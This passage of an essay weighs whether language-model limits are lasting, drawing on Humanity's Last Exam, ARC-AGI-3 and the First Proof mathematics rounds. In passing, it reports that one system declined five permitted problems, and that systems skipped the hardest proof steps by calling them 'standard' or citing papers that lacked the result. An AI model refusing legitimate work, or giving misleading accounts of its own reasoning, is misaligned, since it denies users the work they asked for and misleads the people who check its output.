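These failures are widespread enough to be called "fundamental", but the survey is weaker evidence that they are permanent. To show that the method has a limit, researchers would need a proof like Merrill and Sabharwal's, or a failure that stayed the same through several generations of models while their other scores rose.

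### What happened to earlier apparent limits

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge, written by nearly 1,000 experts. When it came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%, according to Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026). The launch scores were low partly because the exam's makers had rejected every question that leading models could answer. Riemer and Peter think developers have simply trained their models for this exam, and that the higher scores don't bring the models closer to human intelligence. They may be right, but the launch scores still weren't the limit of what language models could achieve on these questions.

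ARC Prize made a clearer prediction before it launched its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It expected that even an AI that solved them would need substantially more actions than a person, and that this difference would continue to separate AI from people. It tested about 500 members of the public. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it used 51.7% fewer actions on average than the median successful player. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 had already roughly matched the estimated success rate of a typical tester. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

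In June 2026, the First Proof project tested AI systems on ten research mathematics problems that mathematicians had solved but not published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems had 24 hours to write proofs for all ten, and about 30 experts refereed the results. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians.

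That comparison is less direct than it sounds, because nobody asked a mathematician to solve all ten problems. The human score is effectively 100% because each contributor supplied a problem they had already solved, in some cases after months of work. Abouzaid and colleagues had also checked in advance that several leading models couldn't solve any of the ten within 30 minutes. The four systems also didn't represent everything AI could do at the time. Husain (2026) notes in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos didn't take part.

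By early August, OpenAI's Astra had solved ten long-open problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which top mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. First Proof published another round in October, with ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, one of the university systems from June, got 9 correct, GPT-6 Astra got 7, MerLean got 4, Siege got 3 and Humanize got none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, and each counted as zero.

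A best score of six or seven in June and nine in October suggests progress, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. The open problems are better evidence, since no mathematician had managed to solve them. They don't make the June scores wrong, but they show that those scores weren't a limit on what language models could prove.

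### Shortfalls that have lasted

These three cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that models soon overcome every apparent limit. Models did badly on all three tests, which drew attention to the tests and gave developers a reason to improve the models. The tests also have answers or proofs that someone can check, which makes it easier to train models for them. Reports that a model has overcome a limit can also be wrong. SiliconANGLE reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

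Several shortfalls have lasted longer. The proof about one-pass transformers has stood since 2022, although models can avoid the limit by writing out their reasoning. KataGo still had trouble with rings of stones after three attempts to fix it. In late 2026, leading models still misread pictures that most people find easy, and METR still found them weak at some work that depends on judgment. None of these shortfalls has disappeared, but most have at least narrowed, and GPT-6.2 Astra does much better on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions than some other recent models.

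First Proof's referees described another weakness in June. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one, calling it a "standard argument" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. The October round graded exposition and attribution separately from correctness, so it will be possible to track at least the citation problem. The organisers also say they have no way to measure whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs. A weakness there could last for years without appearing in any score.

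Problem 4 from the June round, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, would be worth trying again. No system made substantial progress on it. Larry Guth, who contributed it, spent about two weeks on it, using a third of his time. Problem 5 took its three authors four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. So the time people needed didn't predict which of the two problems the systems would fail. If newer models also fail Problem 4 after many attempts, and fail other problems that need the same idea, it would become a good candidate for a lasting limit. But its solution is now public, so testers would need new problems of the same kind to be sure that a successful model hadn't just memorized the solution.

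A fairer record would begin with every claim researchers made at a certain date, not only the ones people remember. Song and colleagues' survey would be a good place to start, because it sorts dozens of failures by type and comes with a public list of the studies behind them. Someone could run current models on all the tests from those studies, under the conditions that bring out their best performance, and count how many failures remain.
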